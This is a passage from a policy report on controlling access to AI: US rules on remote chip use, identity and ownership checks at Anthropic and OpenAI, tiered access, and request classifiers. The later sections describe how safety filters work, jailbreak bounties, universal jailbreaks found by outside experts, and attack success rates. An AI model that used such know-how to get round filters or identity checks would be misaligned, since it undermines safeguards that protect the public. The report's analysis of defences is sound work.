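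BIS's case is less convincing for chips already in a data centre, because it has to argue that changing who uses a chip remotely amounts to a transfer within the country, even though nobody has moved or sold the chip. The case is weakest for existing services that haven't changed. WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. The threatened penalty of "future export restrictions" suggests that BIS is relying on its control over the operator's future chip supply.

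BIS also claims that some past arrangements were illegal from the start. In October 2023 it banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now reads those words to cover chips that a Chinese company mainly used remotely, and it encourages companies that may have broken this rule to report themselves. National Law Review mocks BIS for claiming to discover that the rule had been there all along, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. Those assertions seem hard to reconcile with the May 2025 policy statement, which treated training for Chinese companies as a warning sign, not as already banned.

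In May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for companies whose parent companies are in restricted countries. It added that, until further notice, its guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had, provided they otherwise complied with the regulations. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before making any voluntary disclosure.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this argument for the future by giving BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled technology, including AI chips used through a cloud service. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November. BIS had supported the bill, and a company challenging the rule would surely ask why the agency had sought a power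 it now claims to have already.

That is a fair question, but it doesn't settle the matter. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power so they can avoid litigation. The bill would also cover remote access more generally than the rule, which ties its requirements to particular chips and uses. If Congress passes the bill, BIS could control the service directly and would no longer have to describe a new rental contract as the transfer of a chip.

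### The cost to small operators and the secrecy of customers' work

A small operator may have no export lawyer and little idea who owns its customers' parent companies. Some of these operators fall below the 12 million TPP threshold whoever their customers are. For example, a data centre with 200 H100s and no linked sites has only 3.2 million TPP, which a supplier can confirm by counting the chips. The operator would still have to know whether a restricted company uses more than half of its capacity, but that usually means checking one or two large customers.

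A rough calculation suggests that a medium-sized operator can afford the routine checks too. Suppose it has 1,000 H100s, rents them at $2 an hour each and keeps them 70% occupied. Its annual revenue is about $12.3 million. If it has 30 large customers and an analyst costing $600 a day spends three days on each, those checks cost $54,000. Checking 3,000 small customers at $15 each, the average that American banks paid for basic identity checks, would add $45,000. The total is about 0.8% of revenue.

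This leaves out legal advice, software to count compute across sites, and customers who go elsewhere because they dislike the questions. Those costs are not much lower for smaller businesses, so a company with 100,000 chips will bear them more easily than one with 1,000. BIS could help by publishing a standard questionnaire and stating plainly how to count compute, since each operator now has to pay its own lawyer to interpret the same ambiguous sentence.

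Customers also worry that an operator that looks closely at their work might learn when they will finish a new model or how much they spend on it. Some cloud companies develop their own AI and compete with the customers they serve. Heim and colleagues reply that an operator can measure how much compute a customer uses and estimate the type of job without opening any files. This is a good answer for code and training data, but a competitor could still learn something useful from seeing that a customer had tripled its order.

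The rule is harder to follow where it covers customers' customers. A model company in Singapore can't show that it serves no restricted companies without revealing something about its clients, and the data centre can't tell from traffic patterns where those clients' parent companies are headquartered. An independent accountant could inspect the client list and give the data centre only the number of restricted clients and the compute they use. The data centre could then show its chip supplier the checking procedure and the total TPP without naming anyone. As the law firms describe it, the rule requires suppliers to obtain "sufficient information". That might allow such an arrangement, but an operator would want BIS to confirm this before refusing to give a supplier names.

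## Checking customers who use a model

A data-centre operator with thirty large customers can spend three days checking each one, but a company that serves a model may have hundreds of millions of users and can't investigate them all. Many pay $20 a month or nothing, and the company knows most of them only by an email address. It therefore has to decide which facts to check and for whom. Access rules often make this harder by failing to distinguish between where a user is, where they live, what nationality they hold, and who owns their company.

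### Four tests for one user

Vera, a hypothetical user, is a Russian citizen who lives in Lisbon and works for a Portuguese software firm. A company in Hangzhou owns 60% of the firm. While visiting her parents in Moscow, she opens Claude, Anthropic's model.

Vera can't use Claude while she is in Russia, because Anthropic doesn't offer it there. Her country of residence doesn't bar her. Her nationality doesn't seem to matter under Anthropic's own rules, though the US government's June order would have barred her as a foreign person. That order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. Her employer is barred wherever it operates because its owner is Chinese. When Vera flies home, she can therefore use Claude for her own projects, but not at work.

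| Test | Usual evidence | Rough cost per check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the user is | Internet address, phone location | Under a cent | A VPN hides the real location; honest travellers look suspicious |
| Where the user lives | Residence permit, utility bill, payment card | A few dollars | Old addresses, borrowed cards |
| What nationality the user holds | Passport | A dollar or two | Second passports; documents that don't show nationality |
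| Who owns the user's company | Share register, accounts, signed statement | $15 to several hundred dollars | Shareholders who stand in for someone else; control without a majority |

The costs are estimates, not quoted prices. They leave out the time users spend, and what the provider loses when people give up halfway.

Location is easy to check because every request comes with an internet address. But a virtual private network (VPN), which many companies require their staff to use, sends traffic through a server elsewhere, so the provider sees that server's address instead of the user's. iGuides' *Жителей РФ массово блокируют в популярнейшей нейросети* (2026) describes complaints in May from people who lost access to Claude after changing device or working through a corporate VPN, some of them American subscribers on business plans. According to the Russian tabloid site Life.ru, in *Anthropic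 запретит сотрудникам российских компаний пользоваться Claude*, Anthropic excludes Crimea and four other Ukrainian regions from the places it supports, so a location check also has to distinguish between regions within Ukraine, such as Kherson and Kyiv.

A provider that checks residence using the payment records it already has may find where a customer used to live instead of where they live now. Afisha Daily's *Пользователь Notion выяснил, что платформа отключит все аккаунты, когда‑либо привязанные к картам* reported that in 2024 the software company Notion told a customer it would delete every account ever paid for from Russia, including those that now used a foreign card. An emigrant who had changed banks years earlier would have lost the account. Someone who still lived in Russia but had never paid could use the service again on any trip abroad.

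A passport proves one nationality, but can't prove that the holder lacks another. It also doesn't always show whether the holder is a foreign person under US export law. A Canadian with a US green card is not one, but her Canadian passport won't show that. Driving licences are even weaker evidence of nationality, since many countries issue them to foreign residents.

The ownership test works as it does for rented compute, but each customer brings in much less money to pay for it. If an analyst costs $600 a day, spending an hour checking a company's shareholders costs $75, or almost four months of revenue from a $20 monthly subscription.

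### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic added its ownership test in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that companies from places such as China had kept using its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The test bars organisations that are controlled from such places through their ownership, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

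Anthropic's rule is wider than the US government's suspended 50 per cent rule for exports in that it covers every company with a parent in an unsupported region, while the export rule applies only to companies owned by parties on a government list. It is narrower in that a stake of exactly 50 per cent triggers the export rule but not Anthropic's percentage test. Anthropic doesn't explain how to count a chain of part-owned companies, although its wording on control presumably covers a chain in which each company holds a majority of the next.

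An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, so a loss of $200 million would be about 4%. The announcement doesn't describe how the company finds out who owns a customer.

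Anthropic's revised rules took effect on 12 November 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026), they cover certain entities incorporated, headquartered, majority-owned or controlled in unsupported regions. Russian media reported a new ban, but The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026) notes that Anthropic called the text a clarification of its 2025 rules. Under the site's interpretation, a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company may use Claude.

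The Geek also describes the text as covering foreign companies mainly owned by people or organisations from unsupported regions. This leaves unclear whether where an owner is from depends on residence or citizenship. Suppose a Russian citizen who has lived in Berlin for ten years owns a German design studio. The studio may use Claude if the test is residence but not if it is citizenship, though even then the owner may still use Claude privately. A reviewer at Anthropic needs a written answer before judging the case.

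Anthropic has a separate procedure for checking identity. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects scans, student cards and digital IDs. Because it accepts driving licences, the check can't reliably establish nationality, which suggests that Anthropic didn't design it to do so.

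In June, an Anthropic spokesman said that the ID clause in the company's new privacy policy concerned a small subset of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The company's help page lists more triggers for an ID check than the spokesman described.

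Persona, a verification company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic sets the rules for their use and can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't keep copies. Anthropic promises not to train models on the images and says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is, though on the same page it also allows Persona to use the data for a modest second purpose, improving its fraud prevention.

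A user whose photo fails can retry several times and then contact the company through a form. A user whom Anthropic bans after verification can appeal while logged in to the banned account. The page lists possible grounds for a ban, including repeated violations, being under 18 and creating the account from an unsupported place, but it contains no commitment to tell the user which ground applied and no deadline for a decision.

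OpenAI's main scheme for checking customers, Verified Organization, is for developers. Launched in April 2025, it gives organisations that complete a check access to OpenAI's more advanced models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that the check requires a government ID from a country that OpenAI's developer service supports, and that each ID can verify only one organisation within a set period. That limit makes it harder for one person to verify many shell companies. But the ID doesn't show who owns the organisation, so a director with a Singapore passport could pass the check on behalf of a company owned by someone in Beijing.

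The condition on the ID also makes nationality matter indirectly. Read literally, it would exclude a Russian in Auckland who had only a Russian passport, but accept the same person with a New Zealand driving licence. A user asked in *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, whether Russian IDs qualify and got no official answer.

Refusals can be hard to undo. OpenAI says common causes include a damaged document or details that don't match the account. A developer in Taiwan wrote in *Requesting Staff Assistance* that he was locked out before he could try his passport because his identity card was in Chinese and his account name in English. A forum reply to another user, ryanlldridge, said that an organisation can lose the right to try again after one rejection. For ordinary users, OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company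 can't make exceptions.

These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often the check goes wrong. But the error in the Taiwanese case was foreseeable, because a provider that serves the whole world will see names in many scripts. Such a provider should let people resolve a mismatch by submitting a second document.

### The complaints of October 2026

In October, holders of Russian passports began reporting that they had lost access to Claude right after verifying their identity. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, one wrote on Reddit that he lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa and that Anthropic had charged him for another month two days earlier. People in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences.

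Evidence is mixed on whether showing a Russian passport triggers a ban. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* mentions people who passed the check with Russian driving licences. Mosregtoday's *Забанили после загранпаспорта* describes a man who used Claude from inside Russia through a VPN, lost his account after showing his passport, appealed, and got it back about three hours later. If his story is accurate, the appeal restored access for a user whom Anthropic's location rule excludes.

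The order of events is also weak evidence that the passport caused the ban. Anthropic sometimes asks for documents because an account already looks suspicious, so the people it asks are more likely than others to have used a VPN, a borrowed phone number or a payment agent. A reviewer might have banned some of them for those reasons, whatever the passport showed. A message that one user said came from Anthropic referred to "a large number of signals", but Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has independently authenticated the message. People who pass a check also have little reason to post about it.

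Ivan Kopylov of MWS AI, a Russian AI company, estimated in November that Anthropic had blocked or required checks on about nine in ten active Russian accounts, and that fewer than 5% of those who submitted documents passed. UA.News' *Nearly 90% of Russian users have lost access to Claude* reports that he drew on market contacts, social media posts and a survey of subscribers. The headline overstates his estimate, because an account sent for checks isn't yet lost. Many of these users were presumably in Russia, where a refusal is the correct result, so the pass rate doesn't measure how often the checks make errors.

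Anthropic had not confirmed a cause. It could use its own records to check whether nationality affected the result, by comparing the pass rates of Russian passport holders and others among accounts in New Zealand that it flagged for the same reasons. If 90% of the others passed and only 5% of the Russians did, nationality would clearly be affecting the result, whether or not anyone had intended it.

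### What a 1% error rate does to 10 million users

If a provider checks 10 million users and wrongly refuses 1% of the legitimate ones, about 100,000 people lose access. Whether the check is worth that depends on how many bad actors are among the 10 million and how many of them it stops.

If one in 10,000 of a provider's 10 million users is a bad actor, and the check stops 60% of these 1,000 bad actors, the provider stops 600 and refuses 167 legitimate users for each one stopped. Both the share of bad actors and the share stopped are assumptions. Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to have published figures for either.

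| Who gets checked | Checks | Legitimate users refused | Bad actors stopped | Legitimate users refused per bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 600 | 167 |
| Flagged accounts, 1% error | 100,000 | 995 | 300 | 3 |
| Flagged accounts, 10% error | 100,000 | 9,950 | 300 | 33 |

In the second and third rows, the provider first flags 1% of accounts, including half of the bad actors, and checks only those. It stops half as many bad actors as in the first row. In the second row, it also refuses a hundredth as many legitimate users. The third row assumes that the check goes wrong ten times as often for flagged users, which could easily happen because they travel, use VPNs or pay in odd ways.

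Users who are refused access can return by opening new accounts. A Russian company founder said that when one of his employees lost access to Claude, the employee registered a new account and kept using it, according to Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* (2026). Anthropic warned investors of the same problem in the filing for its stock market listing. If half of the 600 refused bad actors come back, the provider has refused 333 legitimate users for each bad actor it keeps out.

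Appeals are the cheapest way to reduce the number of people wrongly shut out. If all 100,000 appealed and each case took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 2,080 working days and cost $1.25 million, or 12.5 cents for each user checked. If reviewers corrected 80% of the errors, 20,000 people would still be shut out. Reviewers would also restore access to some bad actors, so the provider has to count both kinds of mistake.

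The harm that a check prevents matters as much as the number of people refused for each abuser stopped. Refusing 167 people to stop one spammer isn't worthwhile, but it might be if that one person could otherwise get help with a biological weapon. A provider therefore shouldn't apply the same standard of proof to everything it sells.

### Four levels of access

A tiered design asks for more evidence as the abilities become more dangerous.

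| Tier | What the customer proves | What the customer can use |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | A working email or phone, and a permitted location | The model with all its safeguards |
| Verified identity | A government ID that matches a live face | Higher volumes, and functions that attract abuse |
| Verified institution | That the institution exists, who owns it, and why it needs the ability | Some abilities that the provider blocks for the public, such as testing software for flaws |
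| Named partner | All of this, with a contract, a list of staff and records open to inspection | Models with fewer safeguards, or before release |

Most people only need the first tier, where safety depends on the content filter. The identity check in the second tier makes it harder to open many accounts, but it doesn't show what a customer intends to do, since a criminal can have a valid passport. The provider starts at the third tier to ask whether the customer has a good reason for access.

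Project Glasswing, whose partners get Mythos 5, belongs in the top tier. Anthropic says it is extending the project to about 150 new organisations. If analysts spent ten days on each, at $600 a day, the checks would cost $900,000. The same checks on the 300,000 business customers that Anthropic reported in September 2025 would cost $1.8 billion, about 39% of its revenue that year.

OpenAI has used several tiers of access for cybersecurity. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, which it opened in February 2026, individuals can verify their identity, companies can apply for a whole team, and a smaller group can request an invitation to use more permissive models. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and relax these safeguards through its Daybreak programme. As such a programme grows, its staff can know less about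 each customer, and it becomes more important to have a test of legitimate need that they can apply thousands of times.

Companies that make DNA to order have used such a test for well over a decade. A customer sends a genetic sequence, and the company compares it with the sequences of dangerous pathogens. Most orders match nothing and go ahead after basic checks. If an order does match, staff ask what the customer wants it for. US government guidance from 2023, which is largely voluntary, recommends confirming that the customer's institution is real and does relevant work, for example by looking at its publications or contacting its biosafety officer, who is responsible for the safe handling of pathogens.

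The most useful practice an AI provider can copy is getting evidence from somebody other than the applicant. If a consultant claims to be testing a hospital's network, the provider can look up the hospital's phone number itself and ask the head of security to confirm the claim. If the provider only read a letter supplied by the consultant, it could miss a forgery.

DNA companies' checks are weakest at the first step, the sequence comparison. If it misses a dangerous sequence, nobody asks why the customer wants it. In a test that MIT researchers made public in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Model providers have another difficulty, because an approved customer may send thousands of requests that nobody foresaw, whereas a DNA company judges one order at a time. Approval should therefore name a purpose and expire, perhaps after a year, and the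 provider should check later use against that purpose.

Independent researchers do badly under this system because they have no biosafety officer or head of security to vouch for them. A provider could accept a sponsor instead, such as a professional body or a company that has already paid the researcher for reporting a flaw. Otherwise, qualifying for the third tier will depend mostly on whether somebody works for a large organisation.

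### Customers the provider never meets

These checks assume that the provider deals directly with the customer, which it often doesn't. In 2025 Anthropic made 47% of its sales, about $2.16 billion, through Amazon's and Google's clouds, which collect the payments, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Many of those customers build products for their own users.

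Suppose a company in Singapore offers a translation app that runs on Claude through Amazon's cloud, and a man in Moscow downloads it. The app company sees his email and IP address, Amazon sees the app company's account, and Anthropic may see only the sentences to translate.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers and their users to follow its policy on supported regions, and its terms for Google's cloud had a similar clause in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that the ownership rule covers organisations that reach Claude through cloud services as well as direct customers. These contracts create a duty to comply but are not evidence that anyone does. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* noted that Anthropic announced the ownership rule without saying how it would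 enforce it at cloud resellers.

The company that deals directly with a customer is best placed to check that customer, and its own supplier should confirm that it does so.

| Who checks | Whom, and for what | What goes up the chain |
|---|---|---|
| App company | Its users: location always, identity where the function is risky | A code for each user, and reports of serious misuse |
| Cloud marketplace or authorised reseller | The app company: identity, owners, intended use, any plan to resell | The number checked and refused, with files on request |
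| Model provider | The marketplace and the largest app companies: whether they do the checks | Results for an outside auditor |

The code for each user deserves more attention than it gets. The app company creates it by scrambling the user's email address and sends it with every request. Anthropic still doesn't know who the man in Moscow is, but if he misuses the model, Anthropic can block him without cutting off the app's other users. OpenAI's developer service already has a field for such a code. A dishonest app company could send a new code with each request, so the model provider should compare the number of codes with the number of users the company claims.

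Cloud providers have a financial incentive not to refuse customers, because they kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales, by Reuters' calculation. Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic and compete with it, and may not want to hand over a list of their best customers. An auditor could instead test a sample of the customer files and report only the failures.

Anthropic also has mixed incentives, because enforcing its rules can reduce its revenue. Between January and September 2026, roughly 5% to 7% of the money it took in came from customers who broke those rules, by the company's own estimate in its filing, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) cites. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026), citing the newspaper *Vedomosti*, puts this at between $1.66 billion and $2.33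 billion. The violations include unauthorised resale and use from unsupported countries, but the figures don't separate these from other kinds of misuse. The estimate may rise as the company finds activity it had missed.

Anthropic earned that money before it cut the accounts off, so providers earn more when they detect such customers slowly. Anthropic still expanded its detection in August and September, and warned investors that this could reduce growth. A regulator could remove the incentive for slow detection by making providers give up revenue from customers they would have refused after a reasonable check at the start.

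### Privacy objections, and how far the replies go

In its essay against broad customer checks for AI, the Cato Institute imagines two people who send a model the same request to map a network's exposed services. One is testing a hospital system's defences, and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. If the provider asks what they are doing, the criminal will also claim to be testing a hospital's defences, so asking does little to help the provider tell them apart.

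This argument is right about questionnaires but less convincing about checks that don't depend on the applicant's word, such as the call to the hospital. A gang could still bribe an employee or take over a real security firm's account, but it would have to do more than lie on a form. The example even supports the case for the third tier, because reviewers can sometimes use outside evidence to tell the two people apart when the request alone isn't enough.

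Cato's point about stored records is harder to answer, because descriptions of thousands of companies' security work, kept in one place, would show an attacker which systems have unpatched flaws. Storing identity documents carries a similar risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had reached a contractor's systems and might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the users had submitted in appeals over their age. Leaving the images with Persona protects users if someone breaks into Anthropic, but Persona is a more attractive target because it serves many companies.

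The provider can reduce the damage from a leak by deleting images of identity documents once the check is complete, and keeping only the date, the type of document and the decision. However, an auditor can't re-examine a deleted image. Keeping the images for, say, 90 days would leave time for appeals and for an auditor to check a sample. Providers should be more careful with plans for security tests. If a customer is testing a hospital's systems, for example, the provider can record that the hospital confirmed the work without storing what the tester was looking for.

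Cato also expects that researchers and journalists who know a provider keeps their questions for possible government review will stop asking, or move to foreign and open-weight models. Its essay offers no measurements of this. There is some evidence that customers switch when a provider bars them. Within hours of the news of Anthropic's ownership rule, the Chinese developer Zhipu released a kit for moving from Claude to its own model. But this doesn't show whether customers also leave because a provider's questions put them off. A provider could measure that by recording how many people abandon a request for verification and asking a sample of them why.

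Cato would rather try heavier penalties and better policing first. But it argues that American subpoenas have little effect in many of the countries where attackers live. Longer prison sentences have the same weakness. Cato also suggests supporting better cybersecurity, which doesn't depend on catching anyone and which governments can pursue alongside customer checks.

Keeping the upper tiers narrow answers much of the privacy objection, because most users then never show a document. A provider could ask the remaining users to prove only a single fact, such as their country of residence. A government would issue a digital credential with separate entries for name, date of birth, nationality and country of residence. It would scramble each entry together with a random number and sign the list of results. To prove residence, the user's phone would send the signed list, the residence entry and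 its random number. The provider would scramble the entry and number together in the same way and look for the result on the signed list. A match shows that the government vouched for that entry, and the provider learns nothing about the others. More advanced versions can prove that the country is a permitted one without revealing which.

The European Union has told its member states to offer, by around the end of 2026, digital identity wallets that let users prove a single fact about themselves. Anthropic does not accept digital IDs, according to the June version of its help page, so a user who wanted to prove only one fact would have to photograph a whole passport.

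If a proof reveals only that someone lives in Portugal, a user whom the provider has banned can return with a new proof. The wallet can prevent that by giving each provider a different fixed code for the user. Anthropic would then recognise a returning user, but Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't tell from their codes that they were dealing with the same person. This protects privacy, but it also hides someone who splits a harmful task between the two. A personal credential also doesn't show who owns a company, so a provider that has to keep out foreign-owned firms will still need somebody to read the share register.

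## Filtering requests and answers

A customer who has passed every identity check can still ask a model for something dangerous. Providers rely on classifiers to catch such requests and the answers to them. These classifiers have become cheap to run and fairly hard to defeat. It is harder to decide what they should block and to limit how many harmless requests they block by mistake.

### One request, step by step

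Irena, an invented user, runs the computers at a hospital in Brno. She pastes 300 lines of the hospital's login code into a model and asks what is wrong with the code.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed public account of how a provider might check a customer's request. The Anthropic team's filter blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A filter against hacking can work the same way, and Anthropic's Opus 5 model has one with a similar structure, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

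As the model processes Irena's request, it produces long lists of numbers. A first check, called a probe, multiplies those numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a score. A high score means the exchange looks harmful. The model produces the numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

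If the probe's score is above a threshold, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier, which is itself a small language model. In a background trial on Anthropic's real traffic in December 2025, about 5.5% of exchanges went that far. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the provider stops anything that scores above zero. Irena's code is full of passwords and login attempts, so the probe gives it +2. The stronger classifier rates it as an ordinary code review and gives it −3. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the model starts to answer.

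The classifiers keep scoring the answer while the model writes it, and cut it off if the score gets too high. If they waited for the complete answer, and it took 20 seconds, Irena would look at an empty screen the whole time. To stop one odd word from ending a harmless answer, the researchers trained the probe on its average score over 16 tokens. If fifteen tokens score −1 and one scores +8, the average is −0.44, and the answer continues.

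When an exchange fails the checks, the provider can refuse it, hand it to a weaker model, record it for later review or send it to a person. The delays in this table are estimates because Cunningham and colleagues published figures for computation but not for delay.

| Stage | What reaches it | Computing or staff cost | Delay for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Every exchange | Almost none | None that a user would notice |
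| Stronger classifier | About 5.5% of exchanges | A small model processes the exchange | Probably under a second |
| Check on the answer | Every answer, as the model writes it | Included in the two rows above | None, unless the check stops the answer |
| Weaker model | Requests the filter has flagged | One answer from a cheaper model | A second or two to start again |
| Human reviewer | A small share of flagged cases | Perhaps ten minutes of staff time | Minutes to days |

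The whole system uses 3.5% of the computing that Anthropic's previous filter needed. The original version of that filter added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the two figures are comparable, the new system adds less than 1%.

Fable 5 passes flagged requests to a weaker model and notifies the user. At first, Anthropic didn't notify users when it limited help with developing leading AI models. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. It called hiding the safeguard the wrong trade-off, apologised, and made the safeguard visible within days of the launch. An attacker learns something from a visible block, but an honest user who isn't notified may unknowingly rely on a worse answer.

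### From a written policy to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these filters. Staff first write a "constitution", a list of what the classifier should permit and what it should restrict. For chemical weapons, the list permits content such as explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, and restricts content such as how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals.

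A language model without safety training then writes sample requests and answers for every item on both lists. Software translates and rewords the samples, and adds versions that use known jailbreak techniques. The team trains a small model to classify these samples and a large pool of harmless conversations. The small model learns to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the whole answer will be harmful. Finally, the team chooses the score at which the filter acts. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

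When the policy changes, the team can rewrite the rules and generate new examples within weeks. But the classifier can't settle a question the policy leaves open. Few people have a good reason to purify a restricted chemical, whereas in security testing an honest request and a criminal one can be identical, as with Cato's hospital tester and ransomware gang.

Anthropic divides security requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. It classes finding vulnerabilities as ambiguous and building a chain of exploits as harmful. It also blocks some requests that are probably benign, as a "safety margin". It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

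In biology, Anthropic went further and blocked almost everything. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of why harmful and harmless work are hard to separate. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from toxic components of snake venom. In August the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%, which suggests that most of the earlier blocks happened because the policy was so broad. But requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

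Anthropic also changed which security requests it allows. Fable 5.1, released in September, lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to its *System Card* (2026). That was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do, so within three months Anthropic had decided to offer the public at least part of what had alarmed the government.

### What the published tests found

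In the 2025 study, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most dangerous questions in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten questions. They spent more than 3,000 hours in total, and nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unfiltered model would give.

However, the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests it stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without a filter. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the stricter prototype rather than the version with the acceptable refusal rate.

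The 2026 study measured both on more similar systems. Testers tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions, and the researchers counted a serious hole whenever a single attack got more than five of them answered in at least half the detail an unfiltered model gives.

| Filter | Computing cost (previous filter = 100) | Serious holes per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
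| Previous filter | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are large and convincing. The security improvement from one row to the next is less certain because serious holes are so rare. Testers attacked the final system about 198,000 times over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious hole. At the previous filter's rate, they would have expected 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system is therefore probably stronger than the previous one, but the data can't show that it is stronger than the two in between.

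Bounty hunters may also miss what better-equipped attackers would find. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the filter in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But for biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

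Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion techniques to a science exam, the model's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

The main figures on Fable 5's security filter date from June 2026. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that an automated attacker that could go back and try again after each block succeeded in 5.4% of tests on Fable 5, compared with 56.6% on the older Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful attacks on more realistic ones. A public bounty with about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak, but two jailbreaks worked on particular tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which also drew on tests by the UK institute, concluded that breaking the security filter was "extremely difficult (though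 not impossible)".

In September, the company reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is a different standard from finding no universal jailbreak, so the two statements don't show whether the filter improved. Comparing filters over time requires using the same test each time.

### What Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned

The main addition was a classifier trained to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8.

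The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it isn't evidence of how the filter would handle a new one. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this but didn't publish a number, so outsiders can't tell how much convenience its users gave up to get the model back.

Anthropic also started a reward programme for people who report jailbreaks in Fable 5, began setting up a team to watch for such reports around the clock, and proposed a scale for judging them. The four criteria are how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, but the company drafted the scale after the dispute and benefits from a low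 score. A shared scale would help most if somebody other than the provider did the scoring, since the provider and the government disagreed in June about how serious the jailbreak was.

### 100 million requests, 100 of them harmful

Even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless requests, because harmful ones are rare. Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day, the filter would catch 95 harmful requests and wrongly flag about 100,000 harmless ones.

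The provider then runs a stronger check on everything flagged. This check keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| | Flags a day | Harmful requests among them | Share harmful | Reviewers needed at ten minutes a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 100,095 | 95 | 0.09% | 2,085 |
| After the second check | 1,090 | 90 | 8% | 23 |

At $600 a day for each reviewer, the second check cuts the cost of human review from about $1.25 million a day to under $14,000. It also misses five more harmful requests, so ten of the original 100 get through.

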